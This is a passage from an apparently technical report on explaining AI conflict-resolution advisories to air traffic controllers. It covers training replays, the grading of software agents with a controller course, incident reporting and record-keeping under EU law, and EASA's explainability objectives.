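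The replay links each conflict to its class, the chosen strategy and the resulting change of plan. An instructor can move back and forth along a timeline and stop at any step. In one example, two aircraft are safely apart now, but in about 13 minutes one will descend through the other's level while they are too close horizontally. The radar picture shows their horizontal positions and a panel below shows their levels, so a trainee can drag the timeline to that moment and see the problem. Another view lists one aircraft's planned instructions, with the conditions that trigger and complete each one.

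An instructor could stop the replay before Mallard chooses and ask the trainee for a solution. The replay would also help show knock-on effects that are hard to explain on a live display, such as a sideways move that avoids one aircraft but creates a conflict with another.

However, the replay can't fully justify Mallard's choice. Mallard stops at the first plan that is safe for all aircraft, so a strategy later on its list might have given a shorter route. If it chose a descent because descents come before climbs on the list, the replay shows that order but not why it suits this traffic, so the instructor would have to explain that. Because Mallard works in airspace with predefined parallel lanes, it would move B to another lane or level, or change its speed, but would never propose turning 10 degrees left. Trainees who will turn aircraft onto headings at work need other examples.

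Mallard's failures are at least as useful as its successes for teaching controllers its limits. When Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human, which its designers count as a failure. They also expect that dense groups of aircraft may exceed its abilities, and they would not use it when storms force aircraft off the predefined routes. A controller who has replayed several such cases is more likely to recognise the next one early.

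Controllers have not yet tested the replay. Prototypes run in Bluebird's simulator, and the designers list a proper evaluation as future work. In guided walkthroughs, active British controllers and instructors examined Mallard's conflict classes, example solutions and ranked strategies. They thought its logic broadly resembled their own, and their comments led to changes in the rankings. The walkthroughs give some support to the rules, but they are weak evidence that the display works, because the designers were there to explain what people saw.

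The designers also propose asking controllers to accept each of Mallard's solutions or offer one they would prefer. This could also help instructors see whether two of them who explain a crossing differently would choose different strategies or differ only in wording. If their strategies differ, trainees should hear when each one applies.

### Grading software like a trainee

A replay helps people understand particular decisions, but it takes many decisions to judge whether an agent is competent. NATS already judges people's competence through a five-month basic course, which includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues worked with controllers and instructors for a year to adapt the course's exercises and grading for software.

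Hawk and Falcon could practise on the training exercises but not on the three examination exercises. For each examination run, an instructor scored every competency on a four-point scale and wrote a report. The assessor based the final grades on all the reports together. There is no fixed pass mark, and repeated faults count more than an isolated slip.

Human trainees are graded on six competencies. The project left out communication, because the agents send instructions through software instead of by radio, and human factors, which includes a trainee's attitude and resilience. These were the results for the other four:

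| Competency | What the assessor looks for | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Separation that lasts even if no further instruction follows | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Accurate turns, timely climbs and descents | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Early plans that allow for later traffic | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
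| Coordination | Aircraft leave the sector at the agreed level | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The written comments helped the developers improve Hawk. In January, the assessor found that Hawk had missed agreed exit levels three times and sometimes made short-term plans without considering the overall situation. The developers changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at its agreed level. If both rounds used the same three exercises, some of that improvement may not carry over to other exercises. The basic course is also an early stage of training for a licence, so passing every assessment in it would not make Hawk equal to a licensed controller.

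The grading itself seems to work for software. Instructors scored recorded runs by agents about as consistently as runs by human trainees.

### Why a good record can succeed where reasons fail

Controllers who distrust a whole system tend to distrust its explanations too, since both come from the same software. A grade, by contrast, comes from an instructor, and controllers know the standard because they had to meet a similar one themselves. They don't usually ask a licensed colleague to justify every turn, partly because that colleague has passed the same kind of examination.

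According to Procter and colleagues, trust requires seeing how the agents made decisions, but that alone is not enough. Seeing an agent's plan can also help an instructor tell good technique from luck.

Controllers can also learn from separate grades where to be careful. Someone who has seen Hawk's August results might accept its exit levels fairly readily, but check whether its turns remain safe if no further instruction follows. This is closer to appropriate reliance than trusting or distrusting the tool as a whole. Nobody has yet measured whether showing controllers such grades changes how they use a tool.

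The record also has to be long enough. Neither agent allowed a loss of separation in its three examination runs, but those runs total only 90 minutes. If losses occurred at random at a steady rate, an agent that caused two an hour would still have about a 5% chance of causing none in that time. The assessor's judgement of technique is therefore much stronger evidence about safety than the absence of losses.

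Live data could provide a longer record. The project planned an experiment for 2026 in which an agent would receive aircraft positions and trajectories in real time, according to Aerospace America. Ordinary traffic would also test the agent on situations that no instructor had designed.

### Experts, students and brain signals

Students and experienced controllers may want different things from a tool. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 experts with 10 students at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Seven of the experts were instructors, and four were former controllers working in research or training. The experts averaged 15 years of operational experience, while the students were about to join their first control centre. As part of the ARTIMATION project, both groups saw conflict solutions on a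 black-box display and on a heat map, which coloured an aircraft's safe paths green and its unsafe ones red.

The students expected the tool to help their work more than the experts did (p < .001) and were more willing to use it (p = .002). Both differences were large, but they applied to the tool in general, with or without the heat map. The effect of the heat map did not differ significantly between the groups on any measure. The ratings therefore show that students were more receptive to AI advice, but not that they gained more from the explanation.

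In interviews, the groups did differ over the displays. Students generally liked the clarity of the heat map, though they were interested in both versions. Experts worried about clutter and lost time, and ended up favouring the black-box display. Participants thought the heat map was more useful for training and planning than for live work.

Experience may not have caused these differences. The oldest student was 26 and the youngest expert was 34, so the comparison can't separate the effects of experience from those of age. Most of the experts were also instructors, who may be more critical of proposed solutions because judging them is their job.

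Cartocci and colleagues also recorded brain activity with a headset of eight electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG), and calculated two indices:

workload = theta activity at the front / alpha activity towards the back

acceptance = alpha activity at the front right − alpha activity at the front left

Theta and alpha are frequency ranges in the brain's electrical activity. As mental effort increases, theta at the front of the head tends to rise and alpha towards the back tends to fall, so more effort gives a higher workload index. The acceptance index is based on a theory that links the left front of the brain to approaching something and the right front to withdrawing from it. Neither index differed significantly between experts and students (p = .454 for workload and .094 for acceptance), but a comparison with a group of 21 could easily miss a moderate difference.

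Neither index measures understanding. The workload index was lower with the heat map, but people may use less effort because the picture makes the conflict clear or because they have stopped checking. One trainee might see at a glance that the 10-degree turn takes B into the red area near C, while another might see some green and accept the advisory. Their workload could be equally low, and only a question such as "what if C climbs?" would reveal the difference. The acceptance index is even less informative about understanding, since people can find a wrong explanation appealing.

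The participants rated how comprehensible the solutions were, but the paper's statistical comparisons cover only willingness to use the tool and its expected effect on work. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they also lack data on speed, accuracy and errors. The participants' brain signals can support a claim that a display takes less effort, but a claim about understanding would also need evidence of correct answers or better decisions.

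### When trainees copy the tool

Some controllers, especially students, began to doubt themselves when the AI's proposal differed from their own solution. Participants also warned that relying on AI early in training could shape novices' strategies too soon, but Cartocci and colleagues did not measure this.

An experienced controller usually has a plan to compare with the advisory, but a trainee who first sees an advisory such as "B, left 10 degrees" may never form their own. A good explanation could make this worse, because the trainee can follow the reasoning and feel able to reproduce it without having worked it out themselves.

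A small change to the traffic would expose the problem. If C is left out and B starts 6 NM closer to the crossing point, B arrives 24 seconds before A instead of 24 seconds after it. Without a turn, they still pass 2.2 NM apart, and the conflict looks almost identical on the radar screen. But the familiar 10-degree left turn now leaves 3.0 NM between them, while a 10-degree right turn leaves 7.3 NM. A trainee who has learned to check which aircraft arrives first will avoid the loss of separation that "crossing traffic, left 10" would cause.

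In training, it seems better for trainees to commit to a solution before they see the advisory, and then get an explanation of how the two differ. One controller in the Fennedy study wanted this comparison between their own resolution and the AI's. The MAHALO and ARTIMATION guidelines recommend showing an advisory before the controller has decided what to do, which may suit live work.

Instructors should also include some wrong advisories, such as one based on a level that aircraft C has already left. If the trainee accepts it, the instructor can stop the exercise and show which information was out of date. Some exercises, including a few near the end of the course, should not use the tool at all, because a trainee who does well only with the advisory on the screen has not learned to resolve conflicts.

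Some similarity between how trainees and the tool resolve conflicts is harmless, and may help colleagues anticipate each other's decisions. A training college could test whether early use does harm by giving one group the tool from the start and another group the tool only once they can resolve basic conflicts unaided. It would then compare the two groups on unfamiliar traffic with the tool switched off.

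## Documenting decisions and writing reports

Suppose the AI advises a 15-degree turn for aircraft B, and the executive controller reduces it to 10 degrees without noticing aircraft C. B passes A safely, but just over a minute later B and C pass less than 5 NM apart at the same level. Both flights continue normally. The controller then has to tell a supervisor what happened and write a report, the only task for which all eight controllers in the Fennedy study wanted an explanation.

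Investigators, managers and engineers may read that report days or weeks later. They have more time than the controller had, but they weren't at the workstation, so they need to know what the controller could see, why the software gave its advice, and why the controller did something else. Some of this information is lost within a day or two unless someone arranges to keep it.

### Who reports, to whom and by when

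The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires individual controllers to report events that may pose a significant risk to safety. Pilots and the technicians who install and maintain air navigation equipment have the same duty, so one event can produce several reports.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the events. In its original text, the part on air navigation services includes any failure to maintain the separation minimum, which clearly covers B and C. It also includes sector overloads that could affect the service and avoidance manoeuvres triggered by an aircraft's own collision-avoidance system.

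A bad advisory that the controller catches is harder to classify. Suppose the software loses track of C and proposes turning B by 10 degrees, but the controller notices C and turns B by 15, so separation is not lost. The list covers failures of data processing and misleading information from support services. Its examples of those services include weather information, charts and manuals, but it does not name software that proposes resolutions. Every organisation must also run a voluntary reporting system for anything that staff consider a hazard, and a control centre could ask its controllers to report such advisories there. Otherwise its engineers may hear about the fault only after someone has followed the advice.

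The regulation sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The controller reports to the employer | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event, barring exceptional circumstances |
| The employer reports to the national authority, or to EASA if EASA certified it | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event |
| If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, it sends any preliminary results and planned action | 30 days after the controller's report |
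| The employer sends the final results, where required | In principle, three months after the controller's report |

The stored report must contain at least the date, the place, a narrative, the type of event and a risk classification. It must also identify the aircraft and, for a loss of separation, the airspace. No mandatory field covers an advisory, a software version or the controller's reason. Unless a control centre adds its own fields, these details are recorded only if someone includes them in the narrative.

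The United States relies more on voluntary accounts. The FAA requires its facilities to report losses of separation, but controllers can choose to give their own account through the Air Traffic Safety Action Program. They can also write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes identifying details before publishing reports.

### Recordings that may not last until the report

Control centres record radar data, radio and telephone calls, and datalink messages. Many also record the controller's screen. *Recordings of ATS Operations* notes that radar data can be used to reconstruct the traffic but may not show what the controller saw. C might have been in the radar data while a filter hid it from the display. A screen recording would show the filter, any alerts and the tools the controller used, though not whether the controller looked at C. If the advisories appear on a second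 screen, as they did at first in TAPAS, the centre has to record that screen too.

Some exchanges don't happen over the radio. For example, the planner may have leaned over and mentioned C. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, recommends recording background conversation and sound at controllers' workstations. IFATCA (2026), the international federation of controllers' associations, reports that controllers worry about their privacy and about these recordings being used for purposes other than safety investigations.

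A Dutch proposal published as ICAO's *Safety Recommendation* (2022) asked for background recordings to be kept for 30 days instead of 24 hours of operation. With a 24-hour limit, the planner's remark could be erased two days before the controller's report is due. A control centre therefore has to save its recordings as soon as anyone mentions an event, without waiting for the written report. It has to save the advisory tool's log just as promptly, because investigators may need it for three months or longer.

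### What just culture protects

People report their mistakes more readily if they don't expect punishment. The European regulation therefore requires organisations to follow *just culture*, under which front-line staff are not punished for actions and decisions in keeping with their training and experience. Gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are still not tolerated.

There are three main protections. An employer may not treat staff worse because of what a reporter has disclosed. In disciplinary or administrative proceedings under national law, nobody may use the report against the reporter or the people it mentions. Member states may not start proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only from a report, unless their criminal law provides otherwise.

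These protections do not cover wilful misconduct. They also do not cover cases where someone shows severe disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility, causing foreseeable damage or seriously threatening safety. A controller who honestly overlooked C seems well protected. But third parties can still bring civil claims and national criminal law still applies, which helps explain why some controllers care so much about how a report is worded.

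### What the controllers wanted help with

In the study by Fennedy and colleagues, one participant wanted to know how a scenario had turned into a conflict, what had been done about it and what could have been done better. Another wanted to understand which considerations had gone into the decision and why.

One participant wanted help showing a supervisor why their choice was the safer option. Another wondered whether the AI could put their thoughts into words during the conversation. The only participant who did not need an explanation for talking to a supervisor worried that the advisory might create new problems within two or three minutes. That worry is a reason to consider timing, because a supervisor who arrives while B and C are still close mainly needs to know whether the traffic is safe now and can hear the reasons for the 15-degree turn later.

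The remaining requests were mostly about writing. One participant suggested that the software could cite specific regulations. Another hoped for transcripts and playback to save time on manual work, and for help after a shock, when it is hard to express oneself clearly. Two participants insisted that the report include their own point of view. Two liked the idea that AI could write it "in a way that protects me", and one participant was in both groups.

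In these requests, the controller may need to know why the software advised 15 degrees, and the software can show this if it has kept the reason. The controller may also need help explaining why they chose 10 degrees, a reason the software doesn't have. Most of the writing requests are for this second kind of help.

The log shows little about the controller's reason. The controller may have overlooked C, planned to turn C later, planned a second turn for B after it passed A, or believed that C was at another level. The software would record the same 10-degree instruction in all four cases. Each case points to a different remedy, so a guess in the report could lead the control centre to fix the wrong thing.

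### What to store when the advisory appears

The record has to begin before anyone knows there will be a report. In the example below, the advisory appears at 10:00:00 UTC. The display shows only the turn, and the controller can press "Why?" to see the reason. The version number and times are invented, and the distances come from the earlier calculations.

| What to store | Entry for B |
|---|---|
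| Traffic, as the software received it | Positions, levels, speeds and flight plans of A, B, C and all other aircraft, with the time of the last update |
| Software | Version 2.3; minimum 5 NM; turns in steps of 5 degrees |
| Advisory | Left 15 degrees |
| Predicted distances | Left 15: 10.5 NM from A, 8.2 NM from C |
| Alternatives | Left 10: 7.7 NM from A, 3.6 NM from C. Right 15: 6.0 NM from A, 19.1 NM from C |
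| Reason | Without C, the planner chooses left 10; without A, it chooses no turn |
| Display | "B left 15"; "Why?" button available but not pressed |
| Response | 10:00:06: controller instructs B to turn left 10 degrees |

The radar recording then shows what happened. Suppose B starts to turn at 10:00:12, after the pilot's readback, and no aircraft changes course again until they have all passed each other. B passes 7.6 NM from A at 10:05:42. B and C are less than 5 NM apart for about 28 seconds, from 10:06:46 to 10:07:14, and 3.4 NM apart at their closest.

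The record therefore contains two distances between B and C, the predicted 3.6 NM and the actual 3.4 NM. Both are correct, because the prediction assumed an immediate turn and each second of delay brought the aircraft slightly closer. Replacing the predicted distance with the actual one to make the record consistent would remove evidence of what the software had calculated at the time.

The software should store the traffic data exactly as it received them, including errors. If its last update had put C at the wrong level, its advice would look inexplicable to anyone checking it against corrected radar data. A planner that searches partly at random should also save the *seed*, the starting number for its random sequence, because a rerun without it may produce different advice.

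*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* proposes using Mallard's replay for training. The replay relies on a history of chosen strategies, which would also supply part of this record. An investigator could use it to trace an instruction back to the conflict that caused it.

The record should include the options Mallard excluded and the rule that excluded them, as well as the strategies it chose, because Mallard excludes some options without testing them. Once it has moved an aircraft to the right to resolve a conflict, it can move it further right but not back to the left until that conflict has passed. If an investigator later asks why Mallard did not move the aircraft left, the reason may be that the earlier decision was still in force, even if a left move would have been safe.

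Saving everything could produce a lot of data. Mallard replans every few seconds, which comes to 5,760 rounds in an eight-hour shift if each takes five seconds. For most investigations, it would probably be enough to save a full record whenever an advisory appears, changes or receives a response, plus the ordinary traffic recording in between. But this would miss a conflict for which the software should have given an advisory and didn't, so the centre also needs to keep the software's inputs long enough to rerun the periods without advisories.

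### A report with three separate parts

A short report on the event could look like this:

> A, B and C were at the same level. At 10:00:00 UTC, the software displayed "B left 15". At 10:00:06, the controller instructed B to turn left 10 degrees. B passed A at 7.6 NM. B and C were less than 5 NM apart from 10:06:46 to 10:07:14, with a minimum of 3.4 NM. According to the record saved at 10:00:00 (version 2.3), the software advised 15 degrees because it predicted that B would pass 3.6 NM from C after a 10-degree turn. Without C, it would have advised 10 degrees. The predicted distance from C was available behind the "Why?" button, which the controller did not press. Before reading the software's reason, the controller explained the choice of 10 degrees: "I wanted B behind A. Ten degrees was enough for that and made the detour shorter. I had not noticed C."

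The first part avoids phrases such as "ignored the advisory" or "failed to press the button", which would add a judgement to the facts. It mentions that the controller did not press the button because this shows that the distance from C never appeared on the screen. An engineer could conclude that the display should show C automatically. Without that sentence, a reader might assume that the controller had seen the warning and overruled it.

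The controller should give their reason before they see the software's, because after reading it they may sincerely remember having considered something they had not. Open questions, such as "Which aircraft were you thinking about?", can help a shaken controller without suggesting an answer. The controller can correct or extend this account after watching the replay, as long as the first version stays in the file. The European Union already requires organisations to check stored reports for consistency with the information first collected, which they can do properly only if they have kept the original.

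### Reasons made up afterwards

If the software saved only the advisory and the distances from A, a language model asked later for an explanation could write, "The system advised 15 degrees to provide a larger margin from A." This gets the cause wrong, because the planner would have chosen 10 degrees without C. It is still plausible, since the larger turn does increase the margin from A.

If instructors believed that the software recommended large turns only to keep wide margins, they might teach controllers to reduce those turns. A controller who did so with another aircraft in C's position could cause the same loss of separation again.

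Rerunning the planner without C would expose this error, but only if the rerun used the same software version, settings and traffic data. An updated version may give different advice, or advise the same turn for a different reason. Its explanation would then be correct for the new version but would not explain the advice given during the event.

Neural networks make this harder, because developers often explain them with a second, simpler model. The flow-management half of TAPAS, for instance, used a decision tree that imitated the network. Such a tree may reproduce most of the network's decisions but not the advisory under investigation. Before using the tree's explanation in a report, investigators should at least check that the tree gives the same advice as the network for the same traffic. The two models can still reach the same advice in different ways, so it helps to change the traffic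 slightly and check whether their advice still matches. The report should label such an explanation as an approximation calculated afterwards.

### Hindsight and protective wording

Anyone who knows that B and C passed 3.4 NM apart will easily notice C in the replay. But the controller decided at 10:00:06, when C was still more than 100 NM from B and nothing on the screen showed a need for the larger turn. If B had turned 15 degrees instead of 10 at the same moment, it would have passed 7.8 NM from C. That calculation helps explain the event, but it doesn't show that the controller's choice was unreasonable at the time.

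According to the preamble to the European regulation, member states should not prosecute authority staff who analyse reports if their decisions were appropriate given the information available but prove wrong in hindsight. The same standard would suit controllers. To apply it, investigators could show the screen as it was at 10:00:06 to several of the controller's colleagues who don't know the outcome and ask what they would do. If most of them also chose 10 degrees, a remedy would more likely be found in the display than in the controller.

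Wording that "protects me" can be fair. A good draft might mention the number of aircraft in the sector, or that the screen did not show the distance from C, which a shaken controller could easily leave out. The wording becomes a problem when it changes the reason for the controller's decision. "The controller judged that 10 degrees provided adequate separation" sounds more competent than "I had not noticed C", but it hides that the controller missed C, which is the most useful fact in the report.

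The smoother sentence may not even protect the controller. It suggests a deliberate judgement that turned out to be wrong, whereas overlooking C is the kind of honest mistake that just culture is meant to cover. Since civil claims and criminal law remain a concern, a worried controller would do better to consult a staff representative or a lawyer than to rely on a language model's wording.

Employers and suppliers can also have an interest in how a report is worded. A template that starts every report with "The controller deviated from the system's recommendation" makes the advisory look like an instruction. In the example, "The software advised 15 degrees and the controller instructed 10" gives the same facts without implying that the controller had to follow the advice.

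### What a language model can safely draft

Fennedy and colleagues asked controllers about AI help with reports but did not test a drafting tool. Six of the eight participants had already used software such as ChatGPT for tasks like proofreading emails and writing job applications. That experience may make them comfortable with using AI to draft reports, but it gives them little practice in spotting a wrong aircraft or an invented reason in a safety report.

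Ordinary software can fill in much of the form without a language model. It can copy the date, call signs, aircraft types and airspace from the flight data, and calculate the minimum distance from the radar recording. This would save controllers time with little risk of plausible-sounding mistakes. A language model could then suggest a clearer order for the controller's own account or point out that it doesn't mention the planner. The field for the controller's reason should stay empty until the controller writes in it.

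Small error rates add up in a long draft. Suppose a model makes 20 factual statements per report and gets each one right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, about 18% of drafts will contain at least one. If controllers catch the errors in half of those drafts, 9% of reports will still enter the database with an error. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of drafts contain errors, a team would need to check about 300 drafts and find no errors.

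The kind of error matters at least as much as the number of errors. A wrong distance can be checked against the radar, but an invented reason for choosing 10 degrees may contradict nothing in the recordings. Only the controller can detect it, and a tired controller at the end of a shift may sign a well-written draft without reading it carefully. A centre could measure this in training by planting errors in draft reports on simulated events and counting how many the controllers correct. For real reports, it could link every number to its recording and have the controller confirm the main facts one at a time, though neither step would help much if the controller clicked through without checking.

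If the draft cites a paragraph of the unit's manual, the controller should be able to open that paragraph in the version that applied on the day. The draft must also distinguish a rule that permits the 10-degree turn from one the controller had in mind, because a citation added afterwards can show only that the turn was permitted.

Language models could also sort large numbers of reports, for example to find misleading advisories. If these are rare, even a fairly accurate model may select mostly irrelevant reports. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports describe a misleading advisory, and the model finds 90% of them but wrongly selects 5% of the others. It would select 67 reports, of which only 18 would be relevant. An analyst could still use these as a shortlist, but counting them would overstate the number of misleading advisories more than threefold. If the same model had also drafted the reports,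 a trend in the database might partly reflect the phrases it tends to use.

Confidentiality limits which tools a centre may use. Inside the organisation, only the people designated to handle reports may normally see personal details, except where an investigation absolutely requires it, and the national database must not contain any. A controller who pasted a draft with names into a public chatbot would defeat the purpose of these rules.

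### When the log becomes evidence against the controller

The record that protects controllers from a false account of what happened can also make them afraid to disagree with the software. An advisory tool can count every rejection, and a manager could use the count to rank controllers or to blame those who rejected an advisory before an incident. Controllers would soon learn that accepting the advice is safer for their careers, even when the advice is wrong.

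Incident reports alone can't show whether overriding the software is dangerous. If controllers change one advisory in four and the changes make no difference to safety, about a quarter of losses of separation will still follow a changed advisory. A fair comparison would include the uneventful flights on which controllers changed the advice and the cases where a change prevented a loss of separation. Investigators should examine accepted advisories just as closely, because a record that the software advised a turn doesn't show that the controller checked it.

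The European rules may not fully prevent this misuse. They restrict the use of information from occurrence reports and forbid employers to act against staff because of what a reporter has disclosed. But the tool automatically logs rejected advisories on every shift, whether or not anyone files a report. On a plain reading, the protection for reporters does not clearly cover a manager's review of that log on an ordinary day. The controllers' concerns about background recordings apply to the log for much the same reason.

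Employers can close the gap themselves, because the regulation requires them to write internal just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives. Those rules could specify who may open the advisory log, for what purpose and for how long. Investigators would need the full record of a reported event, while developers could study rejections across the whole centre with names removed. Line managers would not need to see individual controllers' rejection rates.

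## What aviation regulators require

Putting an AI advisory tool into service involves an aviation authority, but what that authority would want to know about the tool's explanations is only partly settled. EASA published the most detailed expectations in March 2024, in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper gives developers early notice of what EASA may ask for. EASA can already cite the paper's objectives in individual approval projects, but doesn't consider them definitive guidance.

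Existing European law requires little explanation of AI advice to controllers. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, on air traffic management, requires a safety assessment that covers the equipment, procedures and people affected by a change. But as EASA points out, it has no requirement to consider human factors in the design of controllers' equipment, although cockpits have had such design rules for years. A developer would have to show that an advisory tool is safe, but the regulation does not specifically require the developer to explain the tool's advisories.

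### Which objectives apply to an advisory tool

The objectives depend on the human's role. At Level 1A, software only supplies better information, such as a more accurate climb prediction, and EASA considers existing interface guidance sufficient. Objectives for user explanations begin at Level 1B, where software helps someone choose an action. At Level 2, the software can also carry out actions while the human oversees it. Tasks are divided in a fixed way at Level 2A (cooperation), while at Level 2B (collaboration) the human and software can exchange arguments and redistribute tasks as they work.

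By this definition, "B, left 15 degrees" belongs to Level 1B if the controller passes it on by radio, and to Level 2 if the software sends it to the aircraft after the controller accepts it. The concept paper isn't quite consistent, because one of its tables lists conflict detection and resolution as a Level 2A example without specifying who sends the instruction. A developer should agree the class with the authority early, since the higher classes bring more objectives. At Level 2B, for example, the software should recognise when an available alternative is better than the controller's plan, argue for the alternative and respond sensibly if the controller rejects it.

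Issue 2 doesn't cover some of the tools described in earlier sections. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning, which TAPAS used, to a later issue. It also doesn't cover rule-based agents such as Hawk and Mallard.

Clear explanations don't make an AI component acceptable if the risk is too high. Air traffic software has an assurance level from 1, the strictest, to 4, depending on how serious the consequences of a failure could be. EASA said it would initially refuse components that use supervised learning at levels 1 and 2. A developer could not use such a component for conflict resolution if the safety assessment put that function at either level.

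### The ten objectives for the controller

EASA turns its definition of explainability into objectives for the developer, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the 15-degree turn that keeps aircraft B clear of both A and C.

| Objective | What the developer should do | For "B, left 15 degrees" |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Work out the need for explanation for each output | Treat a turn that depends on C differently from one that depends only on A |
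| EXP-11 | Present the explanation clearly and unambiguously | "Left 10: 3.6 NM from C", with C circled |
| EXP-12 | Make it relevant enough for the user to judge the decision | Show that the smaller turn fails |
| EXP-13 | Suit the detail to the task, situation, expertise and trust | One line during live work, the full calculation in a replay |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the detail, if the system can be customised | A controller hides the text and keeps the circle |
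| EXP-15 | Define when the explanation is available | Before the turn is due |
| EXP-16 | Provide an explanation or more detail on request | A "Why?" button lists the distances for other turns |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | Check that the software really would advise 10 degrees without C |
| EXP-18 | Train users to handle warnings about unusual inputs or low confidence | A procedure for an advisory marked "low confidence" |
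| EXP-19 | Warn users in time about unsafe operating conditions | "C's level is out of date" |

EASA suggests six examples of what a relevant explanation could contain: the goal, the assumptions behind the training, the usual way of reasoning, the circumstances considered, any trade-offs, and the sources of the data. The paper also warns that long explanations take effort to read and lose their value if the user can't absorb them.

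EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives on the form, content, detail and timing of explanations, but none for EXP-17, the objective on validity. This is a serious gap, because a clear and well-timed explanation can still give the wrong reason for the AI's advice.

Another set of objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, serves developers, auditors and investigators. EXP-09 calls for recordings of what the software did and how the user interacted with it, which would include most of the record proposed for the loss of separation between B and C. EXP-04 calls for an indication of the system's confidence in each output, which can form part of the explanation the controller sees.

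EASA puts reliability before explanation. It says explainability is impractical without confidence in the system's performance, and that evidence of proper training is a prerequisite. The TAPAS controllers similarly asked for solutions that work consistently.

### From guidance to binding rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) covered the launch of the three-month consultation that followed. The proposal contains generic specifications for trustworthy AI, with guidance on human factors. A second proposal will connect these specifications to existing aviation regulations, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA lists the regulations on air traffic management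 and controllers' licences among those affected. The licensing rules could matter for explanations, because EASA counts what controllers learn about a tool in training as part of the tool's explainability.

In 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and asked for comments by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and *symbolic AI*, which works with explicit rules and knowledge, so tools like TAPAS and Mallard may fall within its scope. The announcement mentions no change to the objectives on explanations, but developers should check the new wording before designing to the 2024 text. The general principle seems stable, since a 2026 EASA paper for ICAO asks for a level of explanation that is "fit for the safety and operational context".

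The EU's AI Act affects controllers' advisory tools indirectly, through aviation rules. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including transparency, human oversight and record-keeping. Article 108 amends the EU's basic law on aviation safety so that future rules for certain fields, including air traffic management, must take those requirements into account where AI serves as a safety component. EASA describes its November 2025 proposal as a response to Section 2 and hopes to extend the same framework to other parts of aviation later.

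An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The deadline for an advisory tool will instead depend on the aviation rule and the transition period it sets.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates NATS and is developing its own guidance on AI. It already sets standards for controllers' displays and recommends *assurance cases*, structured arguments that link a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, the January 2026 paper on Project Bluebird's replica of British airspace, uses EASA's objectives because they are detailed and the CAA's guidance will probably align with them.

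The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, like EASA's guidance, treats software that keeps learning in service as incompatible with current certification, as the Bluebird paper notes. This would rule out an advisory tool that continuously adapted to each controller's habits, although a developer could still offer fixed personal settings, such as a preferred separation distance. The FAA runs American air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, so it would both set the requirements for such a tool and use it.

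### What the digital-twin case proves about explanations

The Bluebird paper is one of the few attempts to connect an air traffic agent to EASA's objectives on explanations. Its assurance case starts from the claim that the replica, or *digital twin*, is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. Each of the eleven supporting claims must come with evidence, the assumptions behind that evidence, and the reasons for choosing it. Claim 11 is that the agents "can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity".

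In support of Claim 11, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* describes what the display can show:

- Besides the plan lines and the circles around relevant aircraft, the display can imitate controllers' flight strips.
- The paper matches these features to EASA's suggested content under EXP-12. For example, the exit level agreed with the next sector shows the goal, and the circles show the circumstances considered.
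- For EXP-13, it argues that an assessor watching live needs to see which aircraft influenced a decision, not every branch of the agent's search.
- For EXP-09, the system logs radar data, instructions and safety measures throughout each run.

The paper also proposes counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change in the traffic that would have led to a different decision. For B, this could be "if C were 1,000 feet higher, left 10 would be enough".

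All of this describes how the agents' plans could reach a controller, but it doesn't show that the explanations are accurate. Other claims in the paper come with tests. For the claim that a language model can create traffic scenarios on request, the team requires a perfect score on benchmarks averaged over ten artificial sectors. For another, it compares simulated and real descents of Boeing 737-800s and finds a distance of about 32 seconds between the two distributions of descent times. Claim 11 has no such measurements or threshold. The team acknowledges that it largely leaves EASA's explainability sections out of its analysis. It also calls the case unfinished and doesn't yet claim that the twin is assured.

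The argument for validity is the weakest part. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, evidence for EXP-17 should come naturally from the human assessment of the agents' planning. But an instructor who grades planning judges whether the plan is good, not whether the display shows the real reasons for it. An agent could turn B left by 15 degrees because of C while the display circled only A. The instructor might approve of the turn and never notice the display's mistake. Conversely, Hawk failed on planning in January 2025, but its display could still have shown its poor plans accurately.

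The team could test validity with the deletion test described earlier, removing aircraft singly and in pairs. Whenever a removal changes the instruction, the display should have circled the aircraft removed. If the team found no missing circles in 59 randomly chosen decisions, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such decisions have one. To test the plans, the team could count how often an agent carries out the displayed steps when the traffic develops as predicted. Neither test needs a controller, so the team could run both before asking anyone whether the explanations are useful.

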